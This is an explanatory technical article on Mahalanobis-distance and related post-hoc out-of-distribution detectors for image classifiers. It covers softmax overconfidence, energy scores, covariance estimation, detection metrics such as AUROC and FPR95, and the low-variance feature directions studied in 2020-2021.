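# Mahalanobis distance and Virtual-logit Matching as detectors of out-of-distribution inputs

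## Penultimate-layer features, kinds of shift and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). Classifiers need OOD detection because they have no output for "something else". A network trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of object, none of them apples, will still label a photograph of an apple as one of the ten, such as a frog or a truck. A detector gives each input a score, and a user can set a threshold on that score to decide which inputs to pass to a person.

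Mahalanobis-distance detection (2018) and Virtual-logit Matching (ViM, 2022) are post-hoc detectors, meaning that they use a trained classifier without changing its weights. Both compare a new input's features in the layer before the output with those of the training data. From here on, a higher score means a more atypical input, though many papers use the opposite sign.

### From image to feature, logit and probability

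Nearly all of a deep classifier's layers serve to turn an input x into a vector z = f(x), usually several hundred or a few thousand numbers long. This vector is the penultimate-layer feature. The final layer is much simpler. For each class k it holds a list of weights wₖ and a constant bₖ, and it computes the class's raw score, or logit, as ℓₖ = wₖ·z + bₖ. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

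pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / (exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂) + …), with one term in the denominator for each class.

The probabilities are positive and sum to one, and the class with the largest probability becomes the label. This largest probability is often high even for an input unlike any training example, so it can mislead as a measure of the classifier's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed this to the exponential, which turns a modest lead in logits into near-certainty. For example, a lead of 6 over a rival class gives odds of about 400 to 1. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted digit received an average probability of 91%.

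*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up an input to a ReLU network can push the predicted probability of one class arbitrarily close to 1. ReLU units pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. A network built from them divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor α, it eventually stays in one region, where each logit changes at its own constant rate as α grows. The gap between the fastest-rising logit and the others then grows without limit, so the probability of that class approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical linear coefficients within a region, a condition that an ordinary trained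 network should almost always meet.

Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but classifiers can still be overconfident on images within the valid pixel range. Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images until a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they clipped the scaled images to the valid range, the classifier still gave 99.9% of them more than 95% confidence. The problem was milder with ordinary photographs from outside the training classes. The same classifier averaged 80% confidence on pictures of house numbers, compared with 95% on its own test images. By contrast, the paper proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on an input's distance from the training points, give every class nearly the same probability when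 the input is far from all of those points.

### Kinds of shift

Semantic shift is a change from the training data in what the inputs show, such as the appearance of a new class. Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look or were recorded, while the classes stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the rule linking inputs to labels, P(Y | X), does not.

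Semantic shift has no equally settled formula. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) treats it as a change in the distribution of labels, P(Y). *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) treats it as a change in P(Y | X) with P(X) roughly constant. That fits images poorly, because pictures of a new kind of object usually change P(X) too. In practice, benchmark builders use the label to decide what counts as semantic shift.

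OOD inputs also range from near OOD, which closely resemble the training classes, to far OOD, which plainly differ from them. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) has separate test sets for the two groups.

| Group | Classifier of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | Covid-19 classifier trained on chest X-rays from one source |
|---|---|---|
| ID | A new CIFAR-10 photograph | Another chest X-ray from that source |
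| Covariate shift, familiar class | A CIFAR-10 photograph with added corruption | A chest X-ray from a different hospital |
| Semantic shift, near OOD | A photograph of an apple | An X-ray of bones |
| Semantic shift, far OOD | A handwritten digit | A handwritten digit |

Sources disagree on whether a detector should flag the chest X-ray from a different hospital. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) counts dogs of a breed missing from the training set as OOD, even for a classifier whose only classes are "cat" and "dog". But *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts a blurry image of a dog as ID, because it still shows a dog and the classifier should label it as one. The choice determines whether an alarm on such an image counts as a success or a mistake.

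The criterion for separating near from far OOD also differs between benchmarks. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues sorted test sets by content, counting photographs of objects as near OOD, and digits, textures and scenes as far OOD. They had no obvious way to do this for ImageNet, which has 1,000 diverse classes, so they sorted by how well existing detectors performed on each test set. "Near OOD" on ImageNet therefore partly means "hard for the detectors of 2023", and the finding that near OOD inputs are harder to detect there partly follows from how the test sets were sorted.

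### Covariance and the Mahalanobis distance

To measure how far a feature lies from the training features, we can describe the training features by their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The mean is the average of each coordinate, and the covariance matrix describes the spread around it. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the individual coordinates, which are their average squared deviations from the mean. The entry in row i and column j is the average product of the deviations in coordinates i and j, which is positive when the two tend to rise together.

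An eigenvector of Σ is a direction that multiplication by Σ stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Because Σ is a covariance matrix, its eigenvectors can be chosen at right angles to one another. They are then the axes of the ellipsoid that best fits the cloud of training features, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. The features vary a lot along axes with large eigenvalues and very little along those with small ones.

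The squared Mahalanobis distance of a feature z from the cloud is

D² = (z−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z−μ).

The Indian statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis developed his distance through work on human body measurements. According to Chaudhuri (2020), in *C R Rao and Mahalanobis' distance*, Nelson Annandale asked Mahalanobis in 1920 to help analyse measurements of Anglo-Indians living in Calcutta. McLachlan (1999), in *Mahalanobis Distance*, dates the first published proposal to 1930, and the standard reference is Mahalanobis's *On the generalized distance in Statistics* (1936). The original D² compared the means of two populations. OOD detectors replace one of the means with a single feature vector.

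The eigenvectors show what the formula does. Let v₁, v₂, … be the eigenvectors of Σ, each of length one, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …. Any deviation z−μ splits into components along them: z−μ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …. The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ has the same eigenvectors with eigenvalues 1/λ₁, 1/λ₂, …, so it divides each component by the variance in that direction. Multiplying the result by z−μ once more, and using the fact that different eigenvectors are perpendicular, leaves

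D² = a₁²/λ₁ + a₂²/λ₂ + ….

Each term is a squared deviation divided by a variance, which is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean along one axis. For example, a two-dimensional cloud with μ = (0, 0) and Σ = diag(4, 0.04) has a standard deviation of 2 along the horizontal axis and 0.2 along the vertical one. The point (3, 0) has D² = 9/4 = 2.25, while (0, 1) has D² = 1/0.04 = 25, even though its ordinary distance from the centre is only a third as large. If the cloud is Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction), about a third of its points have a D² above 2.25, but only about four in a million exceed 25. So (3, 0) could easily belong to the cloud, but (0, 1) almost certainly doesn't.

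### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

A detector needs a threshold to turn scores into decisions. Users seldom have a sample of the OOD inputs they will meet in deployment, so they usually set the threshold on ID data alone. For example, they can score 1,000 ID inputs not used in training, sort the scores from low to high, and put the threshold at the 950th. The detector then accepts 95% of ID inputs and wrongly flags the other 5% as OOD.

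FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that score below the threshold, and so pass as ID, when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. The name, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", misleads many readers because "positive" here means ID. A false positive is therefore an OOD input that the detector missed. False alarms, which are ID inputs flagged as OOD, stay fixed at 5% whatever the FPR95. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines the measure this way, as does most of the literature on image classifiers.

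Some papers instead treat OOD as the positive class, so FPR95 becomes the share of ID inputs that raise an alarm when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another and switch between the two versions without saying so. Zhang and colleagues declare OOD the positive class in *OpenOOD v1.5*, which implies the reversed version. Both versions were still in use in July 2026, when *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counted missed OOD inputs and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) counted false alarms. The two versions can give very different values. If ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores follow one with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, the usual FPR95 is about 43% and the reversed one about 90%.

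AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. With ID scores of 1, 2 and 3 and OOD scores of 2.5 and 4, the OOD score is higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. A useless detector gets 50%, and a value below 50% means that the detector tends to rank OOD inputs as more typical than ID inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that swapping the positive and negative classes, along with the sign of the score, leaves AUROC unchanged, so it avoids the confusion that surrounds FPR95.

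Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 30% catches 70 of them but also flags about 495 in-distribution inputs, so roughly seven out of eight flagged inputs are false alarms.

### Maximum softmax probability and energy

Papers on new detectors nearly always compare them with two scores that need only the logits. Maximum softmax probability, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the probability of the predicted class, and its negative is high for atypical inputs. It works better than the overconfidence described above would suggest, because detection depends only on how the score ranks inputs. For example, the digit classifier gave the noise images 91% confidence, but it usually gave real digits more, and the AUROC was 90%. The AUROC was 95% for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against photographs of scenes.

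Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, which skips the softmax:

E = −log(exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂) + …).

The energy is high when all logits are low. The softmax discards the logits' overall level because it depends only on the differences between them. In a three-class problem, logits of (10, 4, 3) and of (2, −4, −5) both give the leading class a probability of 99.7%, but the energies are about −10 and −2. Liu and colleagues show a real example in which one classifier gave a CIFAR-10 image and a house-number image maximum probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99, with energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

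A method can look like a large advance or a marginal one depending on the measure. Averaged over six OOD test sets, the energy score cut that classifier's FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On images of textures, it improved FPR95 from 59.3% to 52.8% but worsened AUROC from 88.5% to 85.2%.

Liu and colleagues also argue that training lowers the energy of training inputs, so energy should track how probable an input is under the training distribution. This is at most a tendency, because the standard training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit of an input shifts its energy by that amount without changing the loss. Some classes also have systematically larger logits than others, regardless of the evidence in a particular image, a weakness that *TriScore* (2026) tries to correct. Even so, the energy score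 remains a standard baseline.

Maximum softmax probability and energy are both computed from the logits, so they miss any change in the feature z that the final layer discards. If z has 512 dimensions and there are ten classes, z can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. Neither score can detect an OOD input whose feature differs from the training features only along those directions. The Mahalanobis distance is computed on z itself, so it reflects a departure in any direction where the training features vary, and it weights a departure of a given size most heavily where they vary least.

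## 2018: Gaussian classes and the first Mahalanobis detector

A classifier's training features tend to form one cluster per class, so a single mean describes them poorly. Lee and colleagues (2018) fitted a Gaussian to each class and scored an input by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Their full method also changes the input slightly and combines scores from several layers. These additions raised detection rates a lot, but Lee and colleagues tuned them on examples of the OOD data. Most later work has kept only the distance in the penultimate layer.

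### Computing the score

To fit the detector, a user runs the n training images through the network and records each feature vector zᵢ. The mean μₖ of class k is the average of the features with that label. The tied covariance is a single matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that measures the spread around these means. If mᵢ is the mean of the class that image i belongs to, then

Σ = ((z₁−m₁)(z₁−m₁)ᵀ + … + (zₙ−mₙ)(zₙ−mₙ)ᵀ) / n.

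Because the formula subtracts each feature's own class mean, the gaps between classes do not count as spread. For a new input with feature z, the Mahalanobis score (MD) is

MD(z) = minₖ (z−μₖ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z−μₖ),

where the minimum runs over the classes. An input whose score exceeds a threshold counts as OOD.

The size of the score means little by itself because it depends on d, the number of feature dimensions. If Σ has an inverse, the squared distance from a training feature to its own class mean averages exactly d, whatever the shape of the class distributions. A network with 512 features therefore produces scores in the hundreds even for ordinary inputs. If the classes were perfectly Gaussian, these distances would have a known standard deviation (32 in this case), and the user could calculate a threshold from theory. Real features may not be Gaussian, so it is safer to set the threshold from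 the scores of ID inputs. *OODformer* (2021), which applies the distance to vision transformers, sets its threshold this way.

Sharing one covariance matrix across classes also makes the estimate more stable. Lee and colleagues used ResNet-34, a common image network whose penultimate layer has 512 features. CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, has only 500 training images per class, so a covariance matrix estimated from a single class would have no inverse. The shared matrix is estimated from all 50,000 training images.

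A user can add a class later by computing its mean and updating Σ, without retraining the network. Lee and colleagues tried this on a network trained on half of the CIFAR-100 classes. After they added the other half, the distance-based classifier scored 40.0% on a measure that combines accuracy on old and new classes, compared with 32.7% for a softmax classifier with an updated final layer.

### Cost and matrices without an inverse

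A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, pointed out that it did not discuss memory or computing requirements (NIPS, 2018). The detector needs little memory. With 512 features and ten classes, it stores 5,120 numbers for the means and about 262,000 for the matrix.

The computing cost depends on how the user evaluates the formula. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, applying Σ⁻¹ separately for each class takes over four billion multiplications per input. It is much cheaper to write Σ⁻¹ as AᵀA for some matrix A, because then

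(z−μₖ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z−μₖ) = |Az − Aμₖ|²,

which is an ordinary squared distance between two transformed points. The user can compute every Aμₖ in advance. A new input then needs one multiplication by A and 1,000 ordinary distances, or about six million multiplications, compared with two million for the classifier's own final layer.

Published timings are much worse than this. *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021) reports 145 minutes for Mahalanobis detection on 60,000 images, against 3 minutes for maximum softmax probability. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) also describes the class-wise distance as computationally demanding. The distance itself can take little computation, so most of the gap in *MOS* probably came from the implementation or from the additions described below.

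Σ has no inverse if the training features do not vary at all in some direction. This can happen, for example, when a ReLU unit outputs zero for every training image, or when there are too few images for the number of dimensions. One remedy is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and gives the remaining directions a weight of zero. The detector then misses any departure along those directions, even though it gives a very large weight to directions in which the training features vary only slightly.

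Shrinkage avoids this by mixing Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ′ = (1−γ)Σ + γsI,

where s is the average eigenvalue and γ is a small number between 0 and 1. If s = 1 and γ = 0.01, a direction with zero variance gets a variance of 0.01 and therefore a weight of 100. The open-source library detectors offers several shrinkage estimators alongside the plain covariance. The choice can affect results, because it changes the weights of the directions with the least variance, whose role in detection researchers examined in 2020 and 2021.

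A covariance matrix for 512 features has about 131,000 distinct entries, so scarce training data can produce a poor estimate even when the matrix is invertible. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. The Mahalanobis score had a higher AUROC than maximum softmax probability on 14 pairs with full training sets, but on only 7 with a tenth of the training data. They attributed the drop to the covariance estimate.

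Lee and colleagues had reported the opposite, that their detector still worked well with few training images while softmax-based scores got worse. One of the NIPS reviewers thought the comparison was unfair because a classifier trained on little data will have unreliable softmax probabilities anyway. The two papers also tested different versions of the method. Tajwar and colleagues used only the penultimate layer, whereas Lee and colleagues' full method also uses lower layers. In a ResNet, these layers have fewer channels, so the matrices to estimate are smaller.

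### Why Gaussian classes give a softmax classifier

Lee and colleagues motivated their model with a result from Gaussian discriminant analysis, a classical method that models each class as a Gaussian and uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable class. If the classes share one covariance matrix, the class probabilities are exactly a softmax over linear logits.

To derive this, let πₖ be the share of inputs that belong to class k, and let Dₖ² be the squared Mahalanobis distance from z to μₖ. The density of class k at z is a constant times exp(−½Dₖ²), and the constant is the same for every class because the covariance is the same. By Bayes' rule,

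P(k | z) = πₖ exp(−½Dₖ²) / (π₁ exp(−½D₁²) + π₂ exp(−½D₂²) + …).

Expanding the square gives

Dₖ² = zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μₖᵀΣ⁻¹z + μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ.

The quadratic term zᵀΣ⁻¹z does not depend on k. It contributes the same factor, exp(−½zᵀΣ⁻¹z), to the numerator and to every term of the denominator, so it cancels. What remains is a softmax over the logits

ℓₖ = wₖ·z + bₖ, with wₖ = Σ⁻¹μₖ and bₖ = −½μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ + log πₖ.

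If each class had its own covariance matrix, the quadratic terms would differ between classes and would not cancel, so the logits would no longer be linear.

But the quadratic term stays in the distance and grows as z moves away from the training features. For example, suppose two equally common classes in one dimension have means at −1 and 1 and a variance of 1. Their logits are −z − ½ and z − ½, omitting the constant that the equal class shares add to both.

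| Feature z | Probability of the predicted class | Energy | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, halfway between the means | 50% | −0.2 | 1 |
| 1, at a class mean | 88% | −0.6 | 0 |
| 10, far outside both classes | over 99.999% | −9.5 | 81 |

The point at 10 is nine standard deviations from the nearest mean, so it almost certainly belongs to neither class. But maximum softmax probability and energy both rank it as the most typical of the three points, while the Mahalanobis score ranks it as by far the least typical.

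The energy score is closely related to the probability density in this model. Adding up the class densities, weighted by πₖ, gives

−log p(z) = E + ½zᵀΣ⁻¹z + constant.

Energy therefore lacks exactly the quadratic term needed to measure how improbable a feature is.

If OOD inputs tend to fall between classes, softmax scores may detect them better than the Mahalanobis distance does. At z = 0, for example, the softmax gives the lowest possible confidence, while the Mahalanobis score is only 1, which is quite ordinary. Tajwar and colleagues built two small two-dimensional datasets, one favoring each kind of score, but used the distance to the nearest training point rather than the Mahalanobis distance. When the OOD points lay far from the boundary between classes, this distance had an AUROC of 100% and maximum softmax probability had 0%. When they lay near the boundary, close to a few stray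 ID points, the distance had 32.5% and maximum softmax probability had 100%.

### Why a softmax classifier does not imply Gaussian features

The derivation shows that Gaussian classes lead to a softmax classifier, but the detector starts from a trained softmax classifier and assumes that its features are Gaussian. A softmax classifier does not guarantee Gaussian features, so Lee and colleagues were right to write only that the features "might also follow" such a distribution.

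A softmax classifier describes how probable each class is at a given z, but not how common that z is. Take any classifier with probabilities P(k | z), and choose any distribution g(z) for the features as a whole. Bayes' rule then gives the class distributions

p(z | k) = P(k | z) g(z) / πₖ,

where πₖ is the average of P(k | z) under g. These classes lead to exactly the chosen classifier, yet their shapes depend on g, which could be almost anything.

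A standard counterexample uses counts instead of continuous features. If z follows a Poisson distribution with mean λₖ in class k, its probability is λₖᶻ exp(−λₖ) / z!. The factor z! is the same for every class, so it cancels, as the quadratic term did in the Gaussian case. The logits, z log λₖ − λₖ + log πₖ, are linear in z even though the model is not Gaussian. Lecture slides from Northeastern University (2023) accordingly describe logistic regression, the two-class version of softmax, as making much weaker assumptions than Gaussian discriminant analysis.

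Even if the features were Gaussian, the classifier's weights would not determine their covariance. Lee and colleagues show in an appendix that, for any invertible Σ, setting μₖ = Σwₖ and adjusting the class shares πₖ to fit the biases produces a Gaussian model with the same class probabilities as the classifier. Each choice of Σ gives different distances, so the detector has to estimate the means and covariance from training features.

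As evidence for the Gaussian model, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance and measured the accuracy. With ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, this classifier was 94.1% accurate, compared with 93.6% for softmax. It was less accurate than softmax with a DenseNet, another type of image network, on CIFAR-100 (74.0% against 77.6%) and with an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet (63.3% against 68.7%).

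High accuracy is weak evidence here, because choosing the nearest class only requires comparing the distances. The term zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same in all of them, so it cancels again. Accuracy can therefore support the linear part of the model, but it doesn't test the quadratic term, which the detection of faraway features depends on.

One NIPS reviewer objected that the paper had not analysed whether the Gaussian assumption was reasonable, and doubted that it would hold outside the deepest layers. Later papers offered other justifications. *OODformer*, for example, argues that layer normalisation makes its features normally distributed. But layer normalisation only standardises the numbers within each vector and then applies a learned rescaling, so it does not make the vectors of different images follow a Gaussian distribution.

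The detector can still work if the assumption is false. A threshold taken from ID scores does not rely on it, and AUROC depends only on how the score ranks inputs. The detector does depend on OOD features tending to lie at larger Mahalanobis distances than ID features, which must be tested experimentally.

### Changing the input and combining layers

The first addition changes the input to lower its score. After finding the nearest class, the detector calculates the gradient of the squared distance to that class with respect to the input, which lists how the distance responds to each pixel value. It then computes

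x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓMD).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each response, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same small amount ε. The network then processes x′, and the detector uses the score of x′ instead of the original score. ODIN, a detector proposed in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, similarly changes the input, but to raise the largest softmax probability. It also divides the logits by a constant.

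For small ε, the score falls by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If every score fell by the same amount, the ranking would not change, so the step helps only when ID scores tend to fall further than OOD scores. Lee and colleagues found that it helped in their experiments, but a reviewer complained that they had not explained why and objected to their calling the change "noise", since it is not random.

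The second addition combines scores from several layers. Lower layers of an image network produce a grid of values for each channel, which the method averages to get one number per channel. It then computes class means, a tied covariance and a Mahalanobis score for each layer in the same way as before. The combined score is

α₁MD₁ + α₂MD₂ + …, with one term for each layer.

Lee and colleagues chose this approach because lower layers often detected OOD inputs better than the final features did, as in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of scenes. To set the weights αₗ, they trained a logistic regression to distinguish ID from OOD images from their layer scores. A layer that does not help with this should get a weight near zero.

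Using both additions takes a lot of computation. The gradient differs from layer to layer, so each layer needs its own changed input, and the network has to run again on each one.

### Detection rates and the effect of tuning

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of each addition using a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with OOD inputs from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The detection rates below are the percentages of SVHN images flagged when the threshold accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. Each rate equals 100% minus the usual FPR95.

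| Detector | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer only | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| Mahalanobis with changed input | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| Mahalanobis with both additions | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The plain score detected far more SVHN images than maximum softmax probability, but far fewer than ODIN. Either addition alone raised it above ODIN, and adding the other brought a smaller gain.

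Some detectors in these comparisons were tuned on SVHN images and others were not. Maximum softmax probability and the plain Mahalanobis score have nothing to tune. For ODIN and the two additions, Lee and colleagues chose ε, and where relevant the layer weights, using a validation set of 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from SVHN. One reviewer objected that having out-of-distribution examples turns the task into ordinary two-class classification.

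Lee and colleagues also tried tuning without OOD data. They instead used ID images altered with the fast gradient sign method, which moves each pixel value a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error. They separately tested the detector on such adversarial examples and reported AUROCs of 92% to 99.9% against four known attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet.

For some pairs of datasets, tuning on these stand-ins worked almost as well as tuning on OOD data, but for others it worked much worse. The table gives detection rates for ResNet-34. LSUN, one of the OOD datasets, is a set of scene photographs.

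| ID data | OOD data | Maximum softmax probability | Full method, tuned on OOD images | Full method, tuned on altered ID images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 32.5% | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 45.4% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.3% | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 18.8% | 90.9% | 56.6% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 98.4% | 94.1% |

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the detection rate was 54.5% without tuning, 75.8% with ID-only tuning and 96.4% with tuning on SVHN. About half of the total gain from the additions depended on having examples from the dataset that the detector was meant to detect.

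Lee and colleagues state that their method, tuned only on ID data, outperforms ODIN even when ODIN is tuned on OOD data. By detection rate, this holds for 15 of their 18 combinations of network, ID data and OOD data. The three exceptions all have SVHN as the OOD data. One of them is the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where ODIN's rate is 86.6% and the Mahalanobis method's is 75.8%. When ODIN was also tuned without OOD data, its rate in that case dropped to 40.3%, so the Mahalanobis method depended less on OOD examples.

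### Why later work kept only the penultimate layer

Tajwar and colleagues used only one layer because layer weights are hard to choose without OOD data. They also set ε to zero except in experiments that allowed tuning on OOD images. In those experiments, the Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 11 of the 16 dataset pairs, compared with 12 when neither detector was tuned. Tuning helped both detectors, so it did little to change which one did better.

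The plain score also gave good results with stronger networks. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned vision transformers, pre-trained on a large image collection, on CIFAR-100 and applied the score to their penultimate features. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the best model had an AUROC of 96%, compared with 92% for maximum softmax probability. The pytorch-ood library once included the input change in its Mahalanobis detector, with a default ε of 0.002, but dropped it in the next release. The library's separate multi-layer version weights all layers equally by default.

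Wang and colleagues found that including lower layers can make the Mahalanobis score much worse at detecting OOD inputs. They tested BiT, a large ResNet variant trained on ImageNet, against four OOD datasets. The score's average AUROC was 86.6% with only the penultimate layer and 56% with lower layers added. Chance is 50%, and maximum softmax probability averaged 77.3%.

They point to a similar result in *MOS*, where Huang and Li found an average AUROC of 62.0% for Mahalanobis detection with the same BiT architecture. Two of the OOD datasets are nearly the same in both papers. On photographs of plants, Huang and Li got 46.3%, worse than chance, whereas Wang and colleagues got 85.7% from the penultimate layer alone. On textures, the figures were 72.1% and 97.3%.

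The drop to 56% came from including BiT's lower layers with unsuitable weights, since giving them a weight of zero would have restored the single-layer result. It does not prove that those layers contain no useful information. But a user without OOD examples has no reliable way to find suitable weights, so the penultimate layer is the safer default for ImageNet classifiers. Researchers working with medical images and text have continued to compare layers.

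## 2020 to 2021: Low-variance directions and the failure on similar classes

The Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to directions in which the training features vary least. Two papers examined how these low-variance directions affect detection, and their findings seem to conflict. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that low-variance directions alone were enough to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found that such directions obscured the signal when a CIFAR-100 classifier was tested on CIFAR-10 photographs, which show similar kinds of objects.

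### Low-variance directions on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted that a softmax classifier's features could have a tied covariance. The final layer takes the inner product of a feature vector with each class's weights, so the predicted class depends largely on the vector's direction from the origin. Each class therefore tends to stretch outward in its own direction, and classes stretched in different directions cannot share one covariance matrix. In a digit classifier with only two features, the classes spread out from the origin like spokes, and the shared ellipse fitted them badly. Yet the Mahalanobis score worked well on real networks, which have hundreds of features. Kamoi and Kobayashi suspected that the score relied on directions that matter little for classification.

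They tested this on a ResNet with 512 features, trained on CIFAR-10. They used principal components, the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix sorted from most variance to least. The first few components held almost all of the variance around the class means. SVHN's images of house numbers spread more widely than in-distribution images, even along components where the training features barely varied.

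The low-variance components contributed little to classification. Logistic regression was 94.1% accurate both with all 512 components and with only the first 9. With only components 10 to 512, its accuracy fell to 20.5%, where chance is 10%. Nine components can be enough because ten class means span at most nine dimensions around their average.

To measure detection with a subset S of the components, Kamoi and Kobayashi defined the partial Mahalanobis distance. It keeps only some terms of the usual sum:

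PMD(z) = sum of aᵢ²/λᵢ over the components i in S,

where aᵢ is the deviation along component i and λᵢ is the variance there. They also tried measuring distance from the mean of all training features instead of the nearest class mean. The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, using the penultimate layer and unchanged inputs.

| Distance | Components | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, to the nearest class mean | All 512 | 93.92% |
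| Mahalanobis, to the nearest class mean | 10 to 512 | 94.05% |
| Mahalanobis, to the nearest class mean | 1 to 9 | 88.09% |
| Mahalanobis, to the overall mean | All 512 | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis, to the overall mean | 10 to 512 | 93.94% |
| Euclidean, to the overall mean | All 512 | 89.33% |

The near-tie between 94.05% and 93.92% is not very surprising, because each component adds about 1 to the average score of a training feature, so the first nine make up less than 2% of the total. Removing them could change the ranking much only if OOD inputs deviated enormously along them. The gap between 94.05% and 88.09% is more informative, although it compares 503 components with 9.

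Kamoi and Kobayashi did not subtract class means in the classification test, so its components differed slightly from those in the first three rows. The 20.5% accuracy should therefore be compared with the 93.94% in the fifth row. This comparison supports the same conclusion, that directions nearly useless for telling the ten classes apart can be very good for detecting house numbers.

### Why dropping the class labels cost almost nothing

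The fourth row of the table is what Kamoi and Kobayashi call the marginal Mahalanobis distance. It fits a single Gaussian, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, to all training features regardless of class:

MD₀(z) = (z−μ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(z−μ₀).

This score uses no class labels, yet its AUROC equals that of the original to two decimals. The reason lies in how the two covariance matrices are related. If πₖ is the share of training inputs in class k, then

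Σ₀ = Σ + π₁(μ₁−μ₀)(μ₁−μ₀)ᵀ + π₂(μ₂−μ₀)(μ₂−μ₀)ᵀ + …,

so the overall covariance is the tied covariance plus the spread of the class means. With ten classes, the added part covers at most nine dimensions.

Now rescale the feature space so that Σ becomes the identity matrix, a step known as whitening, and put the origin at μ₀. The whitened class means mₖ lie in a subspace of at most nine dimensions. Let u be the part of a whitened feature inside this subspace, and r the squared length of the part outside it. The two distances are then

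MDₖ = |u − mₖ|² + r and MD₀ = uᵀ(I+B)⁻¹u + r,

where MDₖ is the squared distance to class k and B is the spread of the whitened class means. Both contain the same r, which collects the contributions of at least 503 of the 512 dimensions. The labels affect only the other nine, and those had little influence on the SVHN result.

The labels also made little difference when Kamoi and Kobayashi added the input change and the lower layers from the 2018 method. Over 18 combinations of network, ID data and OOD data, the AUROCs of the marginal and class-based versions differed by at most 0.8 points. But this held only when they tuned each detector on the same OOD dataset they tested it on. When they tuned both versions on SVHN and tested them on LSUN scene photographs, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the marginal version scored 76.7% and the class-based one 43.4%. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10,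 the class-based version scored higher, at 98.4% compared with 93.0%.

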